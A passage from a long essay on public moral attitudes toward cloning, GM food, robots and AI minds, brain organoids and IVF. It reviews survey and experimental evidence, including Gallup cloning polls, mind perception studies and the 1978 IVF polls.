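Only 47% of the survey's participants called cloning immoral, with 37% disagreeing and 16% unsure, while Gallup polls at the time found more than 80% opposed. May suggests that the explanation dispelled myths about clones as mindless drones, and that the seven-point scale let doubtful people express their doubt. The sample was also small and unrepresentative. If the explanation did make the difference, some of the people who condemn cloning in national polls are picturing something from science fiction.

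Disgust may not cause the moral judgments of people who feel it. May (2016) argues in *Repugnance as Performance Error* that disgust has little influence on moral judgment, whereas critics usually call it morally irrelevant. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin reviewed more than fifty experiments and found that inducing disgust made moral judgments harsher by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, an effect that disappeared once they corrected for unpublished results. However, those experiments induced disgust with something unrelated to the act being judged, while Kass is concerned with disgust at the act itself.

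### Disgust and fear in the dispute over modified food

Psychologists have studied this question in most detail for genetically modified (GM) food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed US adults who matched the population on age, gender and income. Of the 803 people they could classify, 64% opposed genetic modification. Of these, 71% were "absolutists", who said it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. When imagining someone eating GM food, absolutists rated their disgust at 5.48 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters. They were also more easily disgusted in general.

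Gray and Schein (2016) objected in *No Absolutism Here* that perceived harm predicted opposition better than disgust did, even in this survey. Edward Royzman's group questioned whether the survey had measured disgust at all, since people use "disgusting" for almost anything they dislike. In *What lies beneath?* (Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman, 2017), 130 students rated how disgusting they found seven unpleasant situations, such as stepping in dog mess. Three weeks before or after, they rated specific reactions to the situations, including nausea, gagging and feeling "creeped out". They later gave their views on GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research.

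Students who found the situations more "disgusting" were more absolutely opposed to the three technologies (a correlation of 0.25). Opposition was also related to feeling creeped out (0.23), but not to nausea, gagging and loss of appetite (−0.01). The researchers interpret "creeped out" as unease about an uncertain threat, which places it closer to fear. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's views.

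In *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, Inbar and Scott (2018) replied that disgust is broader than nausea and includes the urge to avoid contamination. They asked 1,559 people in the United States, Germany and France to choose a face matching their reaction to someone eating GM food. For salmon, 31% chose a disgusted face and 20% a frightened one, compared with 23% and 19% for an apple.

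The format of the question strongly affected how many people reported disgust. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 922 people to three ways of reporting their feelings about genetically engineering plants and animals for food. When the only options were "angry" and "disgusted", 62% chose disgusted. When there were twelve options, 3% chose "grossed out". When people wrote freely, fewer than 2% mentioned disgust, and only 14% mentioned any emotion. Absolutists who were given twelve options most often chose suspicion (27%) and worry (22%). Part of the gap may come from the subject, because thinking about engineering food in general is less vivid than imagining someone eating it.

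The two groups also disagree about whether absolutists mean what they say. In five further studies, reported in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, Royzman and colleagues found that many people had misunderstood the key question. Almost no absolutists remained once the researchers clarified it and screened out people who could not validly answer. Most opponents were willing to welcome GM food after picturing a world in which it was safe and useful. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) nevertheless found, in national samples totalling 1,599 people, that between 81% (United States) and 93% (France) of opponents called for prohibition regardless of risks and benefits. These people were also less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it, so their answers reflect real opposition. They may strongly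 distrust any assurance that the food is safe, which would look like absolutism in a survey but could change with evidence.

Nobody appears to have run comparable experiments on cloning, so the parallel is uncertain. Still, the existing experiments and May's results together suggest that people oppose new biotechnology at least as much out of worry as out of revulsion.

### Polls on cloning from 1993 to 2026

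Opposition to human cloning was lower before Dolly. Time's *Cloning* reports a 1993 poll, taken after researchers had duplicated a human embryo, in which 58% of Americans called cloning morally wrong. In February 1997, 89% of respondents to a CNN/Time poll called cloning humans morally unacceptable, and 88% in a Gallup poll called it wrong. The figures are not strictly comparable, because respondents in 1993 may have been thinking of split embryos rather than copies of adults. Still, they don't support Kass's worry that films, cartoons and jokes had "softened up" the public.

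Describing a sympathetic purpose raised support for cloning only a little. *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning* (Jones and Carroll, 2001) reports a Time/CNN poll in which 28% thought cloning people was justified to obtain life-saving organs, 20% to help infertile couples and 10% for parents who had lost a child. In another 2001 poll, 54% supported cloning for medical research that would not lead to a birth, while 88% opposed cloning meant to produce a baby. People objected mainly to creating a cloned child, and much less to the laboratory technique. VCU (2004) found a similar split, with support for stem cell research rising from 47% to 53% in a year while opposition to human cloning grew.

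Asked why cloning was a bad idea, about a third of opponents cited religious beliefs, 22% individuality, 22% questionable uses and 14% dangerous technology. But religion cannot explain most of the opposition, because more than 80% of both religious and non-religious Americans opposed human cloning (Carroll, 2001, *Nine in 10 Americans Oppose Human Cloning*). They differed sharply over cloning animals, which only 22% of those who called religion "very important" would allow, compared with a majority of those who called it "not very important".

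Since 2001 Gallup has asked almost every May whether cloning humans and cloning animals are morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gallup's *Cloning* gives these percentages for "morally acceptable":

| Year | Humans | Animals | Year | Humans | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7 | 31 | 2014 | 13 | 34 |
| 2002 | 7 | 29 | 2015 | 15 | 34 |
| 2003 | 8 | 29 | 2016 | 13 | 34 |
| 2004 | 9 | 32 | 2017 | 14 | 32 |
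| 2005 | 9 | 35 | 2018 | 16 | 40 |
| 2006 | 8 | 29 | 2019 | 12 | 31 |
| 2007 | 11 | 36 | 2020 | 12 | 34 |
| 2008 | 11 | 33 | 2021 | 13 | 36 |
| 2009 | 9 | 34 | 2022 | 11 | 38 |
| 2010 | 9 | 31 | 2023 | 12 | 34 |
| 2011 | 12 | 32 | 2024 | – | – |
| 2012 | 10 | 34 | 2025 | 8 | 34 |
| 2013 | 13 | 34 | 2026 | 9 | 27 |

Acceptance of human cloning rose from 7% in 2001 to 16% in 2018, then fell to 9% in 2026. With about 1,000 people in each survey, the 95% interval is about 6 to 12 points for the rise and about 4 to 10 points for the fall. Picking out the highest year exaggerates both changes, but acceptance averaged 14% from 2013 to 2018, well above its level in 2001 or 2026. The difference between 2001 and 2026 could be due to chance. In 2018 Gallup described acceptance as "trending up" over the long term, but the rise did not continue. In every survey, at least 81% called human cloning morally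 wrong.

Moral acceptance of animal cloning fell to a record low in 2026. That drop may have little to do with cloning, since Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of birth control, gambling, teenage sex and having a baby outside marriage also fell significantly that year. Few Republicans, Democrats or independents accept human or animal cloning, so partisan conflict does not explain why the condemnation has lasted.

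### Why the condemnation has lasted

Early condemnation of a new technology can therefore last for a quarter of a century. One possible reason is that nobody has cloned a person, so people still judge human cloning by what they imagine rather than by meeting cloned children or hearing their parents describe an ordinary family life. Animal cloning is an imperfect test of this idea. Pew Research Center notes that scientists have cloned dogs, pigs, cows, horses and cats since Dolly, yet Americans are no more accepting of the practice than they were in 2001. But few people knowingly meet a cloned animal, so the practice may still be unfamiliar to them.

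Human cloning also has no patients waiting for it, and most infertile couples have other options. The 2001 polls partly support this explanation. People were most accepting when cloning would save a life or treat disease, but three quarters of respondents said that helping infertile couples, an obvious group of beneficiaries, would not justify it.

The objection to human cloning may simply be sound. The safety case against it is strong. The team that made Dolly transferred 277 adult nuclei, implanted 29 embryos and obtained one live lamb, and Pew Research Center reports that cloning can introduce genetic errors that lead to early and painful death. Yet only 14% of opponents in 2001 gave dangerous technology as their reason, so most either had another reason or had not put their worry into those words. Kass's deeper objections, about identity and parental control, may also be sound, but the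 polls cannot establish that, because opposition would hold equally steady whether the public had recognised a real wrong or had never reconsidered its first reaction.

These explanations overlap, since the danger to the child is part of why nobody has cloned a person and why no families exist to speak up for cloning. The birth of a healthy cloned child would help separate them. Opposition based on safety should then weaken, and so should opposition that depends on cloned people being imaginary, but anyone who shares Kass's view of procreation would have no reason to change their mind.

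## Perceived minds and the cases of laboratory robots and brain organoids

Few people doubt that a cloned child would think and feel like any other child, so objections to cloning concern how and why someone would make the child. But it is unclear whether a robot or a piece of brain tissue in a dish can feel anything at all. According to mind perception theory, which the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner did much to develop, people grant moral status to an entity according to the mind they perceive in it. Robots and brain organoids test this theory in opposite ways, because a robot can behave like a person without being alive, while an organoid is living human tissue with almost no visible behavior.

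### Experience and agency

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare 13 characters: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, respondents answered one question, such as which of two characters was better able to feel pain, for all 78 possible pairs. The 2,040 respondents completed 2,399 surveys, which covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which character people liked more.

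The researchers then looked for capacities that tended to go together. They used principal components analysis, which replaces a long list of correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions. Each of the 18 capacities contributes one unit of variation, and by a common rule, a dimension is kept only if it accounts for more than one unit. The researchers kept two dimensions, which accounted for 15.85 units (88%) and 1.46 units (8%). They called the larger one experience, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and the smaller one agency, including self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents credited God, for instance, with a great deal of agency but little experience.

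The two dimensions predicted different moral judgments. Respondents' answers about which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Their answers about which character it would pain them more to harm correlated much more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). From these results, Gray and colleagues linked agency to responsibility and experience to rights.

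These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 13 characters. If the characters are treated as independent data points, the 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.85, and about −0.34 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.26. Also, the question about harm was about how respondents would feel, which is not quite the same as how they judge the character's moral status.

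Later researchers questioned whether people perceive minds along only two dimensions, experience and agency. In *Rethinking People's Conceptions of Mental Life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) reported four studies. In each, they found three groups of capacities, which they called body (such as hunger and pain), heart (such as pride and embarrassment) and mind (such as remembering and perceiving). Each group mixed aspects of experience with aspects of agency.

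The disagreement comes partly from method. The analysis can only sort the capacities that researchers put into it, and the 2007 list included hunger but not seeing or hearing. The characters also ranged from a dead woman to God, which makes large differences between them stand out. The disagreement matters for robots because someone may readily agree that a robot sees and remembers but deny that it can feel hunger or pain. A theory that counts all sensing as "experience" would misdescribe that view. None of this undermines the narrower claim that people are more reluctant to harm things they think can feel.

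### Does perceived consciousness change moral judgments?

A correlation across characters cannot show that perceiving a mind causes moral concern. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, came closer to testing this by describing pairs of imaginary alien species, about which participants could have no prior opinion. The species in each pair differed in only two respects. In one pair, both species could see, but only one could distinguish very similar shades of red and learn to connect a light with a treat that came a second later. Scientists who study animals take such abilities as signs of conscious vision.

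Participants chose which of two groups of aliens, each a different species, to save from a fire. They then rated how conscious each species was. In the first experiment, 50 people took part in five chains of ten. The first person in each chain chose between ten aliens of each species. The group with the extra trait always had ten members. If a person saved that group, the next person saw one more alien in the other group, and if not, one fewer. After ten people, the other group had grown to an average of 14.4 when the species differed in vision, and 13.6 when one species had red blood and humanlike DNA. Differences in size and bodily appearance had little effect. The researchers warn that the chains were too short for these numbers to be used as exchange rates between lives.

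Self-awareness gave a less expected result. Aliens that recognised themselves in a mirror and hid when caught stealing scored 17 points higher for consciousness on a 100-point scale, the largest difference, but the other group grew only to 11.6. In three experiments with 652 adults, Mazor and colleagues found that signs of visual awareness added more to moral status than signs of self-awareness, although both had similar effects on perceived consciousness. Perceived consciousness therefore influences whom people would save, but the amount predicts their choices poorly unless the kind is also known. The finding fits badly with the Kantian tradition, which ties moral status to self-awareness.

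### When harm makes people see a mind

Harm can also change how much mind people perceive in a victim. In *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner had participants read about a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse. Participants who read that someone had deliberately harmed the victim attributed more mind to it than those who read about an unharmed one. When the victim was an ordinary, fully conscious person, harm instead led participants to see less mind, which resembles the way people dehumanise those they see mistreated.

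Wegner and others explain this by proposing that people understand a moral wrong as one party hurting another. If an act looks cruel, people expect it to have a victim, and may imagine one where there is none. This makes every survey that finds moral concern and perceived mind together harder to interpret. Someone may object to the kicking of a robot because the robot seems to feel pain, or may come to think it feels pain because the kicking looks wrong.

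### Children, robots and chatbots that protest

*"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), by Peter Kahn and colleagues, describes one of the best-known experiments on a robot's moral standing. Ninety children aged 9, 12 or 15 each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that hidden operators partly controlled. They talked and played with it until an experimenter interrupted the robot's turn in a game and said it had to go into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said it was afraid of the closet, but the experimenter put it there anyway. An interviewer then questioned each child for about 50 minutes.

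Most children said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be a friend. They thought it deserved fair treatment and that nobody should harm it psychologically. But they thought that people could buy and sell it, that it should not vote, and that nobody had to pay it for its work. More than half of the 15-year-olds regarded the robot as having a mind and some moral claims, though to a lesser degree than the younger children did.

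The children's answers partly support the theory, since they credited the robot with feelings and wanted to protect those feelings. They also show that moral status can be partial, because the children would protect the robot from fear but allow it to be sold, a combination hardly anyone would accept for a human child. Every child both spent a friendly fifteen minutes with Robovie and saw it protest, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. If harm itself makes people see a mind, the scene at the closet may have led the children to attribute more feeling to the robot when they answered questions a few minutes later.

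Adults sometimes protect a machine without believing that it feels anything. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the social scientist Lucius Caviola describes an experiment he ran with Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis. A representative sample of Americans exchanged messages with a modified version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious and capable of suffering. In each of three rounds, participants could choose to harm the AI for five cents, and it responded to each harm with a plea to stop. The researchers told participants that the AI would simulate suffering and that, according to experts, nobody could rule out that the suffering was real.

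Most participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer at or near zero, both before and after. Yet on average they chose harm in only about 1.4 of the three rounds, giving up about 8 cents each. When the researchers asked why, participants usually said that the AI probably could not suffer but that harming it was still wrong, or that they did not want to be that kind of person. Their reasoning resembles Kant's argument about cruelty to animals. This restraint is hard to explain by perceived mind alone, although the stakes were tiny and some people may just have wanted to avoid reading an unpleasant message.

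### Artificial and biological minds

People do not judge whether an AI is conscious by its behaviour alone. Ladak and Caviola (2025), in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, found that an AI that behaved exactly like a person seemed less conscious than a person. They ran five experiments with 3,455 participants in total. In the main experiment, more than 1,000 US adults imagined living in 2100 and meeting a new colleague called Emma in an hour-long video call. Emma was warm, a little shy, and talked about her life and dreams. Participants then learned that Emma was an AI that its designers had made indistinguishable from a human, and rated from 0 to 100 how far Emma had real feelings.

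Participants also rated other entities on the same scale. Caviola told PRISM that humans scored close to 100, chimpanzees slightly lower, an ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the story. The second through fifth versions each added a detail to the one before, and the sixth gave Emma a different origin.

| What participants learned about Emma | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
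|---|---|
| An AI that looks and acts human in one video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts also agree that Emma is conscious | Between ChatGPT and an ant |
| The participant also talks to Emma daily for a year and forms a strong bond | Slightly higher, still below an ant |
| Emma is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below an ant |
| Emma also has a humanlike robot body | About level with an ant |
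| Emma was a human friend since childhood, and surgeons replaced her brain with chips, neuron by neuron | Above an ant, but closer to it than to a chimpanzee |

People may discount Emma's behaviour because the designers set out to produce it. That would be sensible with present-day chatbots. Comșa (2026) points out in *AI and Consciousness* that developers train language models to imitate human writing, including people's accounts of their feelings, so a fluent account proves little. Developers also usually train chatbots to deny being conscious, and several models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, firmly did so when Comșa asked them in the spring of 2026. But distrust of imitation cannot fully explain the experiment, because an exact copy of a human brain would do more than imitate a person's outward behaviour.

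Biology seems to matter independently of behaviour. In the first alien experiment, a species with humanlike blood and DNA scored about 10 points higher for consciousness than its counterpart. Caviola wonders whether people doubt Emma's feelings because humans built her, and whether a digital mind that evolved in a simulation would seem more conscious. The sixth version does not show whether her origin matters, because it gave Emma a human childhood, a shared past with the participant and a biological body all at once.

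Some participants may also have rejected what the researchers asked them to imagine. According to Caviola, only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle, whereas the 67 specialists he surveyed with Brad Saad gave it a median probability of 90%. (Caviola accepts that people who study digital minds may be unusually inclined to believe in them.) A participant who thinks conscious AI is impossible will probably still think so after reading a story in which future experts disagree.

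Participants also disagreed widely about the more advanced versions of Emma. Many gave them very low ratings and many others gave very high ones, so the average of "about as conscious as an ant" may describe few people's actual view. Participants only imagined a year of friendship, and Caviola agreed with his interviewer that opinions could change quickly if people formed real bonds with such systems.

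The same survey answers can make the public look credulous or sceptical, depending on how they are reported. Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, found that 67% of Americans attributed some degree of consciousness to chatbots. Caviola does not dispute the data, but notes that anyone who is slightly unsure will choose a number above zero. A person who rates a chatbot 10 out of 100 counts as attributing "some consciousness" to it, but rates an ant far higher, and few people take much trouble to protect ants.

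### What pain and sight change about an organoid

Unlike Emma, brain organoids are made of human cells but have no face, voice or life story. They are grown from stem cells, often derived from a donor's skin or blood cells, and their neurons arrange themselves roughly as they would in an early brain. Researchers use organoids to study diseases and test drugs, and some are trying to connect them to computers. Scientists widely believe that today's organoids are not conscious.

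Koji Ota and colleagues tested whether people's moral judgments about brain organoids depend on what the organoids can sense. In December 2021 they recruited 600 English speakers online and asked them to imagine future organoids. One group read that the organoids had no sensations, a second that they sensed brightness when exposed to light, a third that they felt pain when someone physically stimulated them, and a fourth that they sensed both brightness and pain. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it was permissible to create such organoids, use them in research, expose them to damaging stimuli such as electric shocks, and destroy them. The questions about the last two actions did not mention a research purpose.

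Participants judged all four actions less permissible if the organoids felt pain. Pain accounted for about 5% of the variation in overall ratings that other factors in the experiment left unexplained. Sensing light also made the actions less acceptable, but accounted for only about 1.4%. Participants still leaned towards permitting research on organoids that could feel pain. Across the four groups, average agreement ranged from 4.59 to 5.51 for creating organoids and from 4.73 to 5.77 for using them.

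Some philosophers think consciousness matters morally only when it includes states that are good or bad for the subject, such as pleasure and pain, while others think any conscious experience has some value. Merely sensing light is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so if it changes people's judgments, they seem to lean towards the second view, though they also give extra weight to pain. The alien experiments also suggest this, because people gave moral weight to visual awareness.

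Participants may, however, have taken sensitivity to light as a sign of something else, such as self-awareness. Ota's team checked whether they had inferred pain, and found this no more common in the light-only group than in the group with no sensations. A larger concern is that the researchers dropped 115 people, about a quarter of those they would otherwise have analysed, because their answers contradicted the description they had read. In the group with no sensations, 26 of 116 thought the organoid could feel pain. Removing such people shows more clearly how the description affects those who accept it, but the public also includes people who would not, and the four groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

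One large study appears to contradict Ota's. For *Disembodied Brains* (2024), the sociologist John Evans surveyed 2,095 Americans using experimental descriptions, and interviewed 35. Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) report in *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes* that most of Evans's respondents supported organoid research. Their support depended on their views of nature, such as whether people should conserve it for use or preserve it untouched, not on how conscious they assumed organoids to be. Consciousness may have mattered more in Ota's study because the descriptions named particular sensations and the analysis kept only people who accepted them. The samples also differed. Testing both sets of descriptions on the same people could help explain the conflicting results, but nobody appears to have done this.

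### What people worry about without a prompt

Kataoka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 326 people in Japan in December 2022 for *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*. Of the respondents, 91% had never heard of brain organoids. After reading an overview of the research, 12% were willing to donate cells for it, 24% were unwilling and 64% said it depended on the study's purpose.

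Resistance increased when researchers would decide how to use the cells. Many institutions ask donors for broad consent, which is permission for a wide range of unspecified future studies. When respondents read that such an institution might grow brain organoids from the cells, 36% refused, 37% said it depended, 15% agreed and 13% did not know. Of the 74 who refused and gave reasons, 34 wanted an explanation of the research, 22 disliked not knowing what would happen to their cells, 19 did not want to leave the decision to researchers, and 14 feared misuse. Consciousness was not among the main categories of reasons.

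Respondents may still have been concerned about consciousness, since a question about who controls the cells naturally produces answers about control. The survey also did not include a question about broad consent for other research, such as liver research, so part of the refusal may have nothing to do with brains. Some answers were not firm either. Of the 78 people who had said they would not donate, at most 34 still refused once they saw a list of specific purposes, such as developing treatments. As with chimeras, many people seem to have formed their opinion while answering.

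Americans are also more likely to support brain organoid research than to oppose it. For the University of Wisconsin report *U.S. Public Attitudes About Human Brain Organoids*, Cate, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,030 adults in September 2025. About 59% supported the research, 21% opposed it and 20% took neither side. When asked whether creating organoids was wrong regardless of the benefits, 31% agreed, 42% disagreed and 27% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey's introduction mentioned autism, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, which probably raised support, as naming diseases seems to have done for hybrid embryos in Britain.

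Many of the moral concerns in the Wisconsin survey were about boundaries. Forty-three percent agreed that using organoids would cross lines that nobody should ever cross, and 40% that it would make it too difficult to say what is human. A person can hold either view while believing that an organoid feels nothing. Support for the research differed widely by politics and religion. It was 73% among Democrats, compared with 45% among Republicans, and 78% among atheists and agnostics, compared with 48% among non-Catholic Christians. In Crane's survey about chimeras, religion had made little difference. Mind perception theory does not easily explain these divisions unless the groups also disagree about what organoids can feel.

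Inarimori and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of what patients, donors, scientists and the public think about organoids. They found broad but qualified support, and concluded that practical matters such as commercialisation, consent and misuse concern people more than consciousness does. Their clearest evidence is a Japanese survey in which "unanticipated risks" were the strongest worry, followed by commercialisation and reproductive cloning, with consciousness lower down. In interviews, organoid researchers were also more concerned about donors' consent and communicating with the public than about consciousness.

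The ranking is less certain than the number of studies suggests. The Japanese survey that produced it used the same 326 people as the one on cell donation. Its top category was broad enough to include what organoids might experience, so some worries about consciousness may have been counted there. In an interview study with 28 Dutch patients and members of the public, consciousness was one of the two main concerns. A safer conclusion is that consciousness is a common worry but often not the leading one, and that its rank depends on whom researchers ask and how.

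Ota's results are compatible with the review's conclusion, because a worry can seem remote and still matter a great deal if it comes true. Suppose a person would lower their rating of creating organoids by 0.92 points, the largest gap between Ota's groups, if they learned for certain that organoids were conscious. If they think there is a 5% chance that present-day organoids are conscious, and discount the worry accordingly, their rating falls by only about 0.05 points. Ota's descriptions removed this discount by telling participants to take the consciousness as given. People find it much easier to believe that a company is making money from donated cells, so that worry comes to mind sooner.

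If this explanation is right, support for organoid research may depend partly on a factual belief that new evidence could overturn. Credible evidence that an organoid could feel pain should then make people rank consciousness higher among their worries and be less willing to permit some experiments. Evans's results suggest that the change might be small, since views about nature would remain the same. Repeating the Japanese ranking after such a discovery, with "what organoids might experience" as a separate item, would show which prediction is closer to the truth.

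## Acceptance after arrival and the case of IVF

Organoids that feel pain do not exist yet, so people can only guess how they would react to one. Acceptance after arrival is a rise in approval once a new thing exists and people can see that it works. The usual example is IVF. In the popular version of its history, the public was repelled by "test-tube babies" until the first one, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978, and then embraced them almost immediately.

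Writers often use this history to argue that opposition to other technologies will fade. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* applies it to gene editing, and the science journalist Ronald Bailey applies it to human cloning in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. The best test would be two polls that asked similar samples the same question shortly before and after the birth, but nobody appears to have published such a pair. The available evidence is an earlier poll about something slightly different, two American polls from the two weeks after the birth, and a long Australian series that began three years later.

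### Opinion before the first birth

The phrase "test-tube baby" is older than IVF. Andrew's *The Reluctant Stork* (2016) shows that in Britain in the 1940s and 1950s it referred to artificial insemination, in which a doctor places sperm from the husband or a donor in a woman's cervix or womb. In 1958 the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted donor insemination to be a crime, and the British public was still largely opposed, although popular culture had begun to treat the subject more tolerantly. The practice spread anyway: Christianity Today's *Thoughts on Artificial Insemination* (1957) put the number of such births in the United States at thousands a year, and the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Overview and Summary* (1988) estimated 30,000 births from donor sperm in 1986–87. Yet in a Harris survey of American women from August 1978, reprinted in the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's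 *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), only 49% would let a married couple use another man's sperm, and 40% would not. Decades of successful use had not produced broad acceptance, perhaps because doctors and parents spoke about it guardedly, so few people knowingly met a child conceived this way. Donor insemination also involves a third person, which ordinary IVF does not.

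The main evidence for early horror at IVF itself is a Harris poll that *Life* magazine published in 1969. Bailey reports that a majority of Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Weber, in a review of Robin Marantz Henig's book *Pandora's Baby*, gives the same finding for IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood together, and adds that more than half expected them to encourage promiscuity. Neither account gives the wording of the questions, so the finding does not show how many people objected to a married couple using their own egg and sperm. People can also believe that something is against God's will without wanting to forbid it.

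Some respondents may have been picturing something other than IVF. The University of Cambridge's *Magazine science* describes a 1969 *Life* cover that showed a fetus, with its umbilical cord and placenta, in a Petri dish. In 1975, a questionnaire in the American Scientific Affiliation's *Science in Christian Perspective* still used "test tube babies" to mean human life developed outside the womb. An IVF embryo spends only a few days in the dish, so someone who objected to growing babies in laboratories in 1969 could have approved of Louise Brown's conception in 1978 without changing their mind.

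The clearest opposition came from experts. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), which covered IVF, reported that the most vocal critics were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and that the general public had not yet reacted in a concerted way. But elsewhere it described public reaction to each new advance as bordering on "real fear". The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board, which was advising the US government on whether to fund IVF research, that before 1978 only small, well-informed elites had been concerned about IVF. Most people probably had a vague and perhaps unpleasant idea of test-tube babies, and no opinion about IVF as a treatment.

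### The polls of August 1978

Gallup interviewed Americans on 4–7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth. By then 93% had heard of it, and 42% of those could correctly explain how it had happened. Interviewers then described the procedure to everyone, ending with the embryo growing inside the woman and being born like any other baby. They said that some people opposed the operation because it was "not natural", while others favoured it because it would let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise could not, and asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. 60% were in favour, 27% were opposed and 13% had no opinion. *Gallup Brain*, Kiefer's 2003 look back at the poll, puts the opposition at 28% and the sample at 2,684 adults. When asked about themselves, 53% said they would be willing to have the operation if they were childless and wanted a child, and 36% said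 they would not.

The question gave one reason on each side, but the reason in favour was more persuasive because it named people who would benefit, while the reason against was abstract. The question also left out the risk of birth defects and the disposal of embryos.

In the same week, Harris interviewed 1,501 American women by telephone for *Parents* magazine. Of these, 52% approved of the procedure, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. Among the women in Gallup's sample, 61% were in favour, 29% were opposed and 10% had no opinion. Gallup had explained the procedure and asked which of two views was closer to the respondent's own. This probably led women who would otherwise have said they were unsure to give an answer, more often a favourable one than an unfavourable one.

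Answers to Harris's other questions show that the approval was conditional. Only 52% of women approved of IVF, but 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, so at least 33% supported access without saying they approved of it. Three quarters would allow it only after everything else had failed, and 57% would rather adopt than use it themselves. They opposed federal funding for the research by 50% to 42%.

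In 1978, 63% of women surveyed would have prohibited IVF until further testing showed its effect on birth defects, while 24% wanted it available immediately. This is the best evidence for acceptance after arrival in that year's surveys, because most women wanted proof of safety that only the birth of more healthy babies could fully provide.

The people around Louise Brown knew how much depended on her health. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, doctors carried out more than 60 tests on her in her first days, and the newspaper group that bought her parents' story would pay the full sum only if she had no serious malformation or mental disability. *Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby* describes the British press coverage as straightforwardly celebratory. *Looking into the Test Tube* (Dow, 2019) examines a British documentary, broadcast when Louise was six weeks old, whose producer wanted to convince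 viewers that IVF was morally acceptable. The film showed her naked to prove that nobody was hiding a defect. It appeared too late to influence the August polls, but it offered viewers the kind of reassurance that most of Harris's respondents had wanted.

Some objections to IVF did not depend on whether the baby was healthy. Among women who disapproved of IVF, 47% called it unnatural and 30% gave moral or religious reasons. Support also varied by education and race. In Gallup's poll, 74% of people who had been to college were in favour, compared with 30% of those with a grade-school education, 51% of whom were opposed. Non-white respondents were almost evenly split, at 39% to 41%.

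Approval of IVF was 75% among people who could explain the procedure and 53% among those who could not. Gallup took this as a sign that understanding was the key to approval. But more educated people were much more likely to be able to explain it, and their education may have affected their opinion in other ways.

### A reversal or approval from the start

Bailey sees the Gallup result as a rapid reversal, typical of how people first fear a technology and then embrace it. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group that opposes human cloning, accuses people who tell this story of trying to rewrite history. It cites the same poll to argue that the public's first reaction was "fascination and approval".

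Each side wants to use IVF in a current argument. Bailey predicts that most people will accept the first healthy human clone, and later the genetic enhancement of children. The Center objects to commentators who say the public will get used to cloning and "designer babies" as it did to IVF.

The Center is right that the 1978 polls show early approval and that the evidence for earlier public horror is weak. But a poll taken after the birth cannot show what people thought before it, and by August they had seen a healthy baby on front pages around the world. Bailey's evidence of hostility among officials is stronger. In the 1970s the US government imposed a moratorium on funding IVF research, and Congress considered outlawing the procedure. But these were the actions of politicians, and the public may have been less hostile or less interested.

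Comparing the 1969 majority with the 60% of 1978 exaggerates the change. The two surveys came from different firms and asked different questions. Weber makes this comparison when she calls the 1978 survey "the same poll" and reports that 60% wanted IVF to be available to anyone who wanted it. But Gallup asked only about a husband and wife. When Harris asked about other groups, 22% of women thought IVF should be available to single women who could not have children, and 11% thought it should be available to lesbians or homosexuals.

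The birth probably increased approval, mainly by giving people a concrete case to judge instead of a vague idea. Many people would have been forming their first opinion of IVF, so "reversal" is a misleading word for the change. Even people who wrote to the government were often unclear about what they were judging. The Ethics Advisory Board held 11 public hearings in late 1978, heard 179 witnesses, and received more than 2,000 letters and postcards. Its report to HEW, then the federal health department, noted that many people did not distinguish between fertilising eggs for research and transferring embryos to start a pregnancy.

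### Twenty years of Australian polls

Australia has a much better record of what happened next. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, report 14 national surveys between July 1981 and November 2001, each with about 1,000 people aged 14 or over. Every survey asked whether people approved of the "test-tube baby method" for helping married couples who could not have children. This wording mentions who benefits and gives no reason against the method, which probably raised approval in every survey, but it should not have created a trend because it stayed the same.

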